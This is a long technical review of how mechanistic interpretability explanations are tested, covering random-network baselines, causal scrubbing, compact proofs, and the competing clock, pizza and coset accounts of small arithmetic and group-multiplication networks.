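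Chance is the wrong baseline for a result like that, so the paper proposes comparing the trained network's score with the scores of randomised copies. If the trained network outscores all $B$ copies, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05. This test eliminated some probe findings and substantially shrank others.

Besides randomising the whole network, researchers can randomise a single block of layers to test whether a result depends on what that block learned, or examine partly trained copies to see when in training the result appears. Some controls need only one extra run of the model, so they are practical for large models too.

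In the Pythia results, a trained model that scores 100% with the most complex maps does no better than a random one, so the score is no evidence of a learned algorithm. With linear maps, the fully trained model does much better than the random one, which is evidence that training produced something relevant, even if other information in the network isn't linear. This doesn't show that the proposed algorithm is the right one, because an incompatible algorithm might also beat its own random baseline. Comparing trained and random networks also can't help to choose between an exact decision tree and an exact kernel formula for a trained network, since neither has a score that could fall.

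*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the control to sparse autoencoders. These resemble the transcoders used in Anthropic's attribution graphs, but they reconstruct a layer's activations instead of predicting an MLP's output. Because there are usually too many features to interpret by hand, a language model describes each feature after reading examples of text that activate it. It then uses the description to judge whether the marked words in some text activate the feature. A high score for accuracy suggests that the feature is interpretable.

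Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. One version had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Another kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in the model's input, but had random weights elsewhere. A third used the model's weights from before training.

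In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions mostly overlapped. To check that the scoring method could produce poor scores, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's embedding in the trained model with new random numbers every time the word occurred, and the scores dropped nearly to chance.

Descriptions of a random network's features can be accurate. If a feature responds only to the word "river", "the word river" describes it correctly, and testing that description on more text could have shown it to be wrong. But an accurate description doesn't show that the network learned the feature. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has the kind of sparse structure that autoencoders are designed to find, and that random networks either preserve this structure or add to it. They showed with toy models that both are possible, but didn't determine which one explains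 the result.

This control sometimes separates trained networks from random ones. They were easier to tell apart in the smaller models, and an earlier study of one-layer language models found a clear difference in their interpretability scores. In a study of chess models, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare in the way that most words are, so the input may contain less structure for a random network to preserve.

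They also found that one measure, how widely a feature's activity is spread over different words, did separate trained language models from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a greater variety of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In randomised models, most features remained tied to one word or a few. Variety alone doesn't indicate abstraction, though, because it was also high when every word received fresh random numbers, and the features in that case had almost no describable meaning. Only the trained models combined greater variety in later layers with descriptions that still worked.

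## Bracket checking and maximum finding: explanations tested by resampling and by proof

Heap and colleagues found that a feature can be described accurately even in an untrained network. A test that measures how much of a network's success at a task an explanation accounts for avoids this problem, because an untrained network has no success to explain. Researchers have tried two such tests on networks small enough for an explanation to cover everything that matters to the task. One swaps activity inside the network wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. The other turns the explanation into a proof about the network's accuracy.

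### Swapping whatever shouldn't matter

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced the first test in 2022. The researchers write an explanation as a diagram of steps and state which part of the network performs each one. The diagram implies that some differences between inputs are irrelevant at a given point. Suppose an attention head only checks whether a sequence has as many opening brackets as closing ones. When the network reads "(())", we should be able to replace that head's activity with its activity on "()()" without changing the network's output. For parts of the network that aren't in the diagram, the replacement activity can come from any input.

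Causal scrubbing makes all of these swaps at once. It works backwards from the output through the steps that feed into it, and at each step it picks a random input that agrees with the original on the one feature that supposedly matters there. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before. One run of the fullest test on Redwood's bracket network combined activity from up to 51 sequences.

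The test also avoids a problem with alignment maps, which Sutter and colleagues showed can perform the algorithm's computation themselves. It doesn't need a trained map because the researchers only name the part of the network that corresponds to each step of the algorithm. They don't have to translate that part's activity into the step's values.

### A network that checks brackets

The bracket network has three layers with two attention heads each. It classifies sequences of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced, with 99.99% accuracy on random sequences.

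According to the explanation, a head in the first layer computes what share of the brackets from each position to the end are opening ones. In a balanced sequence, that share is exactly half at the start and never more than half after that. Two later heads check whether the share at the start is half and whether the sequence begins with an opening bracket. A third checks whether the share exceeds half at any later position. The sequence "())(" has two brackets of each kind and begins with an opening one, but it fails the third head's check because the share at the last position is 100%.

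The researchers scored each version of the explanation on a scale where 100% is the network's normal loss and 0% is its loss after they shuffled its answers among the inputs.

| What the explanation covers | Score |
|---|---|
| Two heads compare the numbers of brackets, a third checks the nesting | 88% |
| The same, but the two heads also check the first bracket | 93% |
| Also how the two heads get their information | 88% |
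| Instead, how the third head gets its information | 84% |
| All of it together | 72% |

The first version allowed swaps between "(())" and ")()(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. But the two heads treat a sequence that begins with a closing bracket as unbalanced, so these swaps made the network reject balanced sequences. Adding the check on the first bracket raised the score to 93%. The researchers point out that they could not have known from the original 88% alone that anything was missing.

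Their first account of where the third head gets its information scored 77% because of another mistake. They had assumed that the first-layer head attends only to brackets from the current position onwards, but it also attends slightly to earlier ones. Allowing for this raised the score to 84%.

The 72% figure is hard to judge. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, so a program that ignored the brackets and gave every sequence a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of 0.573, which is 87% on the same scale. By that standard, the fullest explanation did worse than no explanation. It did better on accuracy, since the network still got 82% of sequences right after the swaps, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The network's loss was high because it assigned high probabilities to its wrong answers.

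The researchers also tested a popular account of induction heads in a two-layer language model. The account scored 35%, and reached 86% only after they added several more pathways. Because they made these additions while watching the score, as they had with the bracket network, the early failures are better evidence than the later successes.

In comments on the post, Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, later wrote that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores, and that these results led Redwood Research to abandon interpretability a few months later. In his view, nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy, and others rarely use causal scrubbing partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that explanations of several toy models had held up well under tests of this kind.

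### False explanations with perfect scores

The one-step explanation "the network works out whether the brackets balance" scores 100% because it allows swaps only between sequences with the same answer, and these swaps can't lower the score. A high score is therefore impressive only if the explanation, including each of its steps, is detailed. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives the example of a program that compares 1/x with 1/y. The explanation "it compares x with y" gets a perfect score because, for positive numbers, the result of either comparison determines the result of the other.

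More seriously, an explanation can be false and still score 100% because its errors cancel. In another example from the same post, a program adds four numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1. A fault makes every answer 2 too high. Someone wrongly proposes that the program ignores the last number. To test this, causal scrubbing replaces the last number with 1 or −1 at random. Half the time the number stays the same, and the answer is still 2 too high. A quarter of the time 1 replaces −1, and the answer is 4 too high. In the remaining quarter −1 replaces 1, and the answer is right. The average error is still 2, so the false explanation passes, although the swaps changed half of the answers.

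Similarly, when the researchers made the account of the bracket network's third head more specific, its score rose from 77% to 84%, although a more specific explanation allows more swaps and should do no better. The extra swaps had mixed in activity from other sequences, which diluted stray signals that a sequence was unbalanced, so the researchers rejected the improvement as illegitimate.

One remedy is to let a critic choose the most damaging swaps that the explanation allows. In the adding example, the critic would always make the last number 1, and the average error would rise to 3. Another remedy is to compare the answers one input at a time. A reply to the post defends averages because networks contain random noise, and an explanation of why a network does well shouldn't be penalized for failing to reproduce that noise. That seems fair for an explanation of average performance, but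 a complete explanation also has to cover the individual answers.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, count the inputs on which an explanation and a network disagree, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel out. They also compare intermediate results, using four conditions they call axioms. Two require the explanation's result after each step to match the network's, both when the explanation has carried out all the earlier steps itself and when it starts from the network's result one step before. The other two require the network's final answer to stay the same when the explanation's result is put back into the network, again in both cases. The researchers estimate from a sample of inputs how often each condition fails.

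They tried this on a small transformer trained to decide whether any setting of up to five true-or-false variables satisfies all ten given conditions, such as "a or not b". Their explanation is that the first layer processes the conditions, 34 neurons in the second layer test the 32 possible settings, and the network outputs "yes" if any of those neurons is active.

The explanation of the first layer matched the network on all 80,000 test puzzles, which puts the true error rate below about 1 in 27,000 with 95% confidence.

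The neurons were harder to explain. In a simple account, each neuron becomes active if any of certain settings works, while a more detailed account uses a decision tree for each neuron. The simple account mispredicted the pattern of active neurons on about 31% of puzzles, and the detailed one on about 18%. But when the researchers substituted each account for the network's own steps, the final answer changed on only 0.3% of puzzles with the simple account and 1.3% with the detailed one, so a test of the answers alone would have favoured the less accurate description of the neurons. These low rates depended on setting active neurons to an artificially high value. Without that, the answer changed on about 13% of puzzles with the simple account and 25% with the detailed one.

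The researchers still have to decide what counts as a match. Palumbo and colleagues applied the same conditions to a well-known explanation of a network that does modular addition. When they counted two internal states as equal if both would affect later steps in the same way, they found no mismatches. When they rounded the internal values to one decimal place, the middle step failed on essentially every input. Rounding may count differences that don't matter as mismatches, while the more lenient rule comes close to testing only the final answer.

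Small errors at each step can also build up. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the errors fall on different inputs, the whole chain is wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues therefore test consecutive steps together as well as individually.

### Proving that a network finds the largest number

A proof covers every input, so it accounts for rare failures that a sample can miss. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63 (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

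Each network has a single attention head and no MLP. The explanation is that the head attends far more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so in (12, 50, 49, 7) the 50 gets about 3.4 times as much as the 49. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences.

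A proof in this setting consists of a program that reads a network's weights and outputs a percentage, and a mathematical argument that the network's true accuracy is at least that percentage. The simplest proof runs the network on all $64^4$ (16,777,216) sequences. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.

A shorter proof relies on the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average of its inputs. A mixture of several smaller numbers can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. To be sure the network is right on (12, 50, 31, 7), it is enough to check simpler sequences such as (12, 50, 12, 7) and (31, 50, 31, 7), which contain only the largest number, the last number and one other. There are 87,360 ways to choose those three values, with a few cases to check for each.

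Even shorter proofs check pairs of numbers instead of triples. They use the rest of the explanation, including the finding that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on which number comes last. They can therefore treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and check only the worst case.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
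| Check triples | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs, using the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one mathematical refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. They also checked the approach on another 604 networks with different sequence lengths. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but they also left less of the network to be filled in by measurement. A proof that runs every sequence needs about a billion measured numbers, 64 scores for each input. A proof that checks triples needs about 16,000, and one that checks pairs needs about half that or less.

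The guarantee drops because the proof has to allow for the worst that any unexplained part of the network could do. Gross and colleagues describe this as an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to their most harmful values. Because the proof assumes the worst case, lucky errors can't help a false explanation as they can in causal scrubbing.

If the looseness comes from gaps in the explanation, networks that fit the explanation better should get stronger guarantees from proofs of the same length. Gross and colleagues tested this by measuring how completely a number's size determines the attention it gets. The guarantees were stronger in networks where size dominated, but even in the clearest case this accounted for only about 41% of the variation in their strength. Gross and three other researchers later found that a more detailed explanation of group multiplication, a generalisation of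 ordinary arithmetic, also gave a tighter bound without a longer proof.

### Small errors that add up

The refinement in the last row of the table shows how worst-case reasoning can go wrong. Suppose that the right answer's lead over a wrong one is the sum of two terms that both depend on the largest number in the sequence. The terms are 0 and 10 for some sequences and 10 and 0 for others, so the lead is always 10. But a proof that uses the lowest value of each term separately gets 0 + 0, which doesn't establish that the network is ever right. The refinement moves the part that varies with the largest number into a single term, so the proof no longer combines two worst cases that never occur together. Someone has to identify that part before the refinement can be made.

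Often there is no such pattern. A hundred errors of +1 or −1 with random signs usually add up to about 10, but a proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues ran into this when they tried to simplify the attention calculation, which multiplies several matrices together. Simplifying the product as a whole gave a small error, but when they simplified the matrices one at a time, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless.

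They call this the problem of compounding structureless errors, and they suspect there is often no short explanation of why a network's small errors don't build up. If they're right, this is a problem for complete explanations as well as proofs. The network would work partly because a great many small errors happen not to line up, and showing this may require working through them all. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the project, has since pursued estimates of typical behaviour as an alternative to proof.

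### How much a guarantee supports an explanation

A high guarantee from a short proof is strong evidence that an explanation has captured something about this particular network. The guarantee can't exceed the true accuracy, so an untrained network, which gets most answers wrong, can't get a high one. A printout of the weights doesn't yield a short proof, because the only way to use it is to run the network on every sequence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore recommend compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

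A low guarantee is much harder to interpret. The proofs that guaranteed 35% and 70% relied on the same explanation of the same networks, and differed only in the mathematics. A cruder bound on the error in one approximation lowered the guarantee to 0.0003%. If the explanation is wrong, the proofs are still valid but give weaker guarantees. So a low guarantee might mean that the explanation is false, that it is incomplete or that nobody has found a good enough proof, and someone defending the explanation can always claim the last.

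A strong guarantee supports only the parts of the explanation that its proof uses. The proof of the 95% guarantee uses very little of the account of attending to larger numbers, and the proofs that use all of that account guarantee about 70% at best. None of the proofs explains how the weights do the copying, because Gross and colleagues found no shortcut for that part and had to multiply the matrices out. They also say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights into the networks.

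The guarantee covers accuracy on sequences in which every number is equally likely. It doesn't cover how confident the network is, and it doesn't rule out a different explanation that supports an equally good proof. For example, two explanations of an XOR network that disagree about which neuron determines the answer could each lead to a proof that the network is always right.

### Attempts on larger networks

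Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one network design and one task. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) tries to automate the process, using verification software to find circuits in image-recognition networks with guarantees that hold over a continuous range of inputs, not just the ones tested. These circuits were provably more robust than those found by standard methods. The guarantees cover only the circuits, so they make partial explanations more reliable but don't extend them to the rest of the network.

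*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) attempts a proof about a whole language model, a 33-million-parameter network that writes simple stories. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but one set of features has to reconstruct the activations at many layers. The proof follows the gap between the model's real activations and the crosscoder's version of them from each layer to the next. If $\varepsilon^{l}$ is the largest possible gap at layer $l$, then

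$$\varepsilon^{l}\le K^{l}\,\varepsilon^{l-1}+\tau^{l},$$

where $K^{l}$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $\tau^{l}$ is the new error that the crosscoder makes there. If every layer could double a difference, a gap of 0.01 could grow to about 10 after ten layers, even if the crosscoder made no further errors.

Much of the new error in the MLPs comes from features that act on the same neuron, because their combined effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. The proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies only about 30% of the total input from features, so most of that input is counted as error. Penalising overlap during training raised the strongest feature's share to 60% with almost no downside. In one layer, a crosscoder trained with a somewhat stronger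 penalty kept 63% of its performance with only the strongest feature at each neuron, compared with 10% for an ordinary one.

With these methods, the researchers obtained a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer. For the whole model, as they had expected, the errors were too large for the proof to guarantee anything. Worst-case reasoning accounts for only part of the error. Even when they used all the features and measured the result directly, the crosscoder's share of each layer's contribution fell from over 90% in the first layer to 13% in the last.

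## Modular addition and group multiplication: explanations later found incomplete

Gross and colleagues tested their own explanation of how a network finds the largest number, but for small networks that do arithmetic, other people have done much of the testing. Since 2023, several teams have announced full explanations of such networks. Later teams have checked these explanations on similar networks that they trained or downloaded, and found something missing.

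### Adding on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised those pairs early on but did badly on the rest for thousands of passes through the training data. Then its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues claimed to "fully reverse engineer the algorithm" the network had learned.

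In their account, the network places the numbers around a circle and adds the angles, as on a 12-hour clock. Measured clockwise from the top, 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. The angles add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°. The number at 60° is 2, so 5 + 9 is 2 modulo 12.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

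$$\cos(wa+wb)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin(wa+wb)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb.$$

Here $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, 30° on the clock. For 5 and 9, the cosines are −0.87 and 0, and the sines are 0.5 and −1. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which are the values for 60°.

The network then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is right. On the clock, the right answer, 2, scores 1 and 3 scores 0.87. With 113 numbers around the circle, the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, one circle is too imprecise, so the network uses several. At frequency $k$, adding one moves $k/113$ of the way around the circle. Nanda and colleagues found five important frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted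 equally, the right answer's total score is 5 and its neighbours' is about −2.

The weights fitted this account closely. The matrix that turns neuron activity into scores consisted almost entirely of waves at the five frequencies, with a remainder of under 0.55% of its size. Five cosine terms explained 95% of the variance in the more than 1.4 million scores (113 for each pair of numbers). In ablation tests, removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced an already tiny loss by 70%. The account could have failed these tests, because if the network had relied on a memorised table of sums, its scores should have been spread over many frequencies and removing five should have made little difference.

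Nanda and colleagues also used the account to study training, by measuring the same five frequencies in earlier versions of the network. They found that the mechanism had formed gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Throughout that period, the network still did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. Its accuracy on them jumped only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

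Nanda and colleagues described the inputs and outputs of the MLP neurons, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. The trigonometric identities multiply cosines and sines, whereas a ReLU neuron adds up its inputs and sets a negative total to zero. Also, 79 of the 512 neurons did not meet the researchers' standard for fitting the expected pattern at a single frequency.

### A second way to add

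Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that some networks add using an algorithm they called the pizza, rather than the one described by Nanda and colleagues, which they called the clock. They compared networks with ordinary attention, which can depend on the input, and networks with constant attention, which always gives the two numbers equal weight. They concluded that ordinary attention tends to produce the clock and constant attention tends to produce the pizza.

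*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes the pizza algorithm in four steps. The network places both numbers on a circle, averages the two points, doubles the angle of the average and scores the possible answers. On the clock face, the point halfway between 5 and 9 is in the direction of 7, at 210°. Doubling that gives 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2.

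The algorithms give the same answer here but differ in confidence. The halfway point between 5 and 9 is only half as far from the centre as the numbers themselves, so the pizza score for 2 is 0.5. For 7 + 7, which also makes 2, the halfway point is on the circle and the score is 1. The clock score is 1 for both sums. In general, the pizza score at one frequency is

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

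When the two numbers are opposite each other, like 3 and 9, the halfway point is the centre of the circle and has no direction. The pizza algorithm therefore needs other frequencies, at which the same two numbers aren't opposite.

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every possible input and confirmed that it doubles the angle. But Yip and colleagues, who included Lawrence Chan from the original team, point out that a full list of inputs and outputs is no shorter than the thing it describes. They wanted to know how the MLP doubles the angle.

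They found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Each neuron corresponds to one value of $\phi$ and contributes a thin rectangle to the area. The left side of the formula applies the ReLU to half the angle of the sum, and the right side gives the score for the full angle, so adding up the rectangles doubles the angle. The formula predicts that the shift in a neuron's output should be twice the shift in its input, and the weights matched this prediction almost exactly. Yip and colleagues used this explanation to bound the MLP's error without running it on every pair of numbers.

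Yip and colleagues also explained why the scores of supposed pizza networks looked more like clock scores than they should have. They traced the resemblance to extra waves at twice each main frequency, which help when the two numbers are nearly opposite. The shape of the scores is therefore poor evidence about which algorithm a network uses, and this weakens one of the original arguments for the clock.

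### Doubts about the clock itself

Yip and colleagues studied only networks with constant attention, so they did not fill the gap in the explanation of Nanda and colleagues' network, though the gap they filled may be the same one. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock algorithm does not occur naturally, and that networks with either kind of attention use essentially the pizza algorithm.

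The researchers found that each first-layer neuron receives a wave that depends on $a$ plus a wave that depends on $b$, with no product of the two. Order doesn't matter in addition, so they expected both waves to have the same shift. If the shifts match, the neurons at one frequency together contain only the sum of two points on a circle, which is what the pizza algorithm starts from. The researchers proved this and checked that the shifts matched in hundreds of trained networks.

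They also downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one of each supposed type. In both, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance in the input to the neurons at one frequency, as expected for a pizza. Neurons in both were also most active when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of a pizza.

This seriously challenges the clock explanation, but it doesn't settle what the 2023 network does. Nanda and colleagues had reported that two of that network's four attention heads computed approximate products of sines and cosines, which is hard to reconcile with neurons that receive only sums. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also used addition modulo 59. Their finding about sums is about the inputs to the ReLU, whereas Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' activity after it.

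One problem is that the original account by Nanda and colleagues was vague about where the multiplication happens, attributing it to the attention and MLP layers. Yip and colleagues describe the clock as an algorithm in which the MLP does the multiplication, while the McGill University group behind the 2025 work attributes it to attention. There has been no such confusion about the frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues listed exactly.

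In an earlier paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), most of the same group proposed a description that covers both algorithms. The paper compares the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that you can identify any whole number from 0 to 90 from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In the networks, each frequency likewise narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the answer is the candidate that is in all the sets.

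McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to follow the theorem exactly, using frequencies that divide the modulus. Many of the learned frequencies didn't, and neurons at those frequencies looked no different from the others, so the researchers loosened their description to include them. The looser description is harder to contradict, and it can't be used to tell whether a network uses the clock or the pizza because it fits both. But it still yields a risky prediction, that the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained matched this prediction. The researchers still don't know how many neurons each frequency needs, or why some simple networks use every possible frequency while deeper ones use only a few. They ask whether the networks might be doing something that everyone has missed.

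Analyzing a network with the wrong mathematics can make it look more complicated than it is. Earlier researchers found that networks for multiplication modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the use of frequency analysis suited to addition. Under an analysis suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5.

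### Rearranging three objects

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group. Another is the set of six ways to rearrange three objects in a row, including leaving them as they are. These form a group mainly because doing one rearrangement after another always amounts to one of the six, and each can be undone by one of the six. Unlike in addition, order can matter. Swapping the first two places and then the last two turns ABC into BAC and then BCA. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

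Researchers have trained networks to take two rearrangements of a set of objects and output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, which make 14,400 ordered pairs.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the account of addition to groups in general. They proposed that a network represents each element of a group as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. For example, the rearrangements of three objects form a group. If the objects are placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each rearrangement is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for doing one rearrangement after the other.

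To score a possible answer $c$ for inputs $a$ and $b$, the network would calculate

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for $a$, $c^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $c$, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If $c$ is right, everything cancels, leaving the matrix for "do nothing", which has a trace of 2. If what remains is a reflection, the trace is 0, and if it is a rotation, the trace is −1. The clock is a special case, because the trace of a rotation is twice the cosine of its angle.

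As evidence, Chughtai and colleagues reported that the network's scores correlated with these traces, its first and last layers appeared to store the matrices, and its neurons appeared to multiply them. Their ablations also indicated that this mechanism accounted for most of the network's performance.

### A rival account of the same networks

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated the set-up for five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

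Their account relies on subgroups and cosets. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the two rearrangements of ABC that keep A first. Its cosets divide the whole group into sets of equal size. One way of forming them here sorts the six rearrangements by which letter comes first: ABC and ACB; BAC and BCA; CAB and CBA.

Stander and colleagues found that neurons test which coset the answer belongs to. For example, a neuron might test whether two rearrangements, applied in turn, move the object in first place to last place. They do if the first rearrangement moves that object to the position from which the second moves an object to last place.

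A neuron can compare the positions by adding two numbers. The first rearrangement contributes 1, 0 or −1 if it moves the object to place 1, 2 or 3. The second contributes −1, 0 or 1 if it moves the object in place 1, 2 or 3 to the last place. The total is zero only when the positions match. If we swap the first two places and then the last two, both contributions are 0 and A ends up last, in BCA. In the opposite order, both contributions are 1, the total is 2, and A ends up in the middle, in CAB. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative totals, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to detect those. Enough neurons of this kind can rule out every wrong answer.

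The evidence for cosets was extensive. The group of permutations of five objects has only 156 subgroups, so Stander and colleagues could check every neuron against all of them. Across 228 networks, over 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within them. Removing the neurons that didn't fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on this group, and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

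The researchers also changed the networks in ways that should have predictable effects. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. They also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which turns negative totals positive. If the coset account is right, this should help because a neuron no longer misses half the mismatches. The loss fell, even though the network had never trained with absolute values.

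### Why both accounts fitted

Much of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits the coset account equally well. Suppose the correct answer is BCA. The table compares each possible answer's matrix score with the number of objects it puts in the same place as BCA does.

| Possible answer | Objects in the same place as in BCA | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|
| BCA | 3 | 2 |
| BAC | 1 | 0 |
| ACB | 1 | 0 |
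| CBA | 1 | 0 |
| ABC | 0 | −1 |
| CAB | 0 | −1 |

The matrix score is always one less than the number of matching places, so a network that only counts matches produces scores that correlate perfectly with the traces. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version. Activity that is constant on cosets also tends to look concentrated on particular matrix representations, the pattern Chughtai and colleagues had found in the weights.

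Testing whether the networks store the matrices and multiply them could have distinguished the accounts. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks do either, except in the trivial case where the "matrix" is a single number, 1 or −1, depending on whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. They concluded that they had "completely" reverse engineered the networks.

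### A third account, tested by proof

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both earlier accounts correctly described individual neurons but didn't explain how the neurons work together. The coset account, for example, requires a neuron's total to be zero when the answer is in a certain coset, but doesn't determine how large the total should be otherwise. If the total were often close to zero in those other cases, the network would fail. The account also omits the constants that the network adds to its scores.

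Wu and colleagues noticed that the matrices move a small set of points among themselves, just as rotating or reflecting a triangle moves its corners. For five objects, the simplest case is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of points, $b$ and $b'$, and a full circuit has a neuron for every pair. For inputs $x$ and $y$, the score for answer $z$ is

$$f(z\mid x,y)=-\sum_{b,b'}b^{\top}\rho(z)\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a-a^{\top}\rho(y)\,b'\big],$$

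where $a$ is a fixed direction, used to turn each point's position into a single number.

No neuron multiplies $\rho(x)$ by $\rho(y)$, so the matrix account was wrong about that step. But because the matrices only shuffle the points, the neurons' total depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is "do nothing" exactly when $z$ is right. The neurons together therefore achieve the same result as multiplying the matrices. The formula also explains the cosets, since a neuron's input from $x$ depends only on where $x$ moves a particular point. Wu and colleagues proved that any neuron input with both earlier properties must have this form.

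They turned their account and the coset account into compact proofs, which use an explanation to guarantee a network's accuracy without running it on every input. Under their account, an ideal network behaves the same way on every pair of inputs, so the proof only requires running one pair and bounding how far the real network departs from the ideal.

On 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, these proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to try every pair. Wu and colleagues report useful guarantees for a majority of the networks, but they guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and nothing for roughly half. The coset proof guaranteed nothing for any network.

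The failed proofs led the researchers to networks that worked differently. In some, the direction $a$ varied between neurons, and in others, some pairs of points had no neuron. The 55 networks with neither problem had an average guarantee of 91.7%.

The coset account's zeros are weaker evidence against it, since Wu and colleagues wrote the coset proof themselves and admit that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. Their repeat of Stander and colleagues' interventions is more damaging. They used a network that they knew the coset account couldn't describe, and the results went in the same direction as before. A network that works differently can therefore pass these tests, even though they had looked demanding.

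The new account also explained why networks for five objects learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, which Chughtai and colleagues had observed but couldn't explain. According to Wu and colleagues, the more common one needs only five points, and so 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and 100 neurons. The data from Chughtai and colleagues could have contradicted the new account, but ranking all the representations by the number of points they need gives the published order of frequency.

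### How others were able to correct these accounts

Nanda and colleagues released their code and their trained networks, as did Zhong and colleagues, so later researchers could check the same networks or train new ones of the same design. Researchers outside Anthropic can't do this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training these networks also takes little enough computing power that researchers can repeat it hundreds of times. If Wu and colleagues had studied only one network, and it had fit their account, they would have missed the networks that don't.

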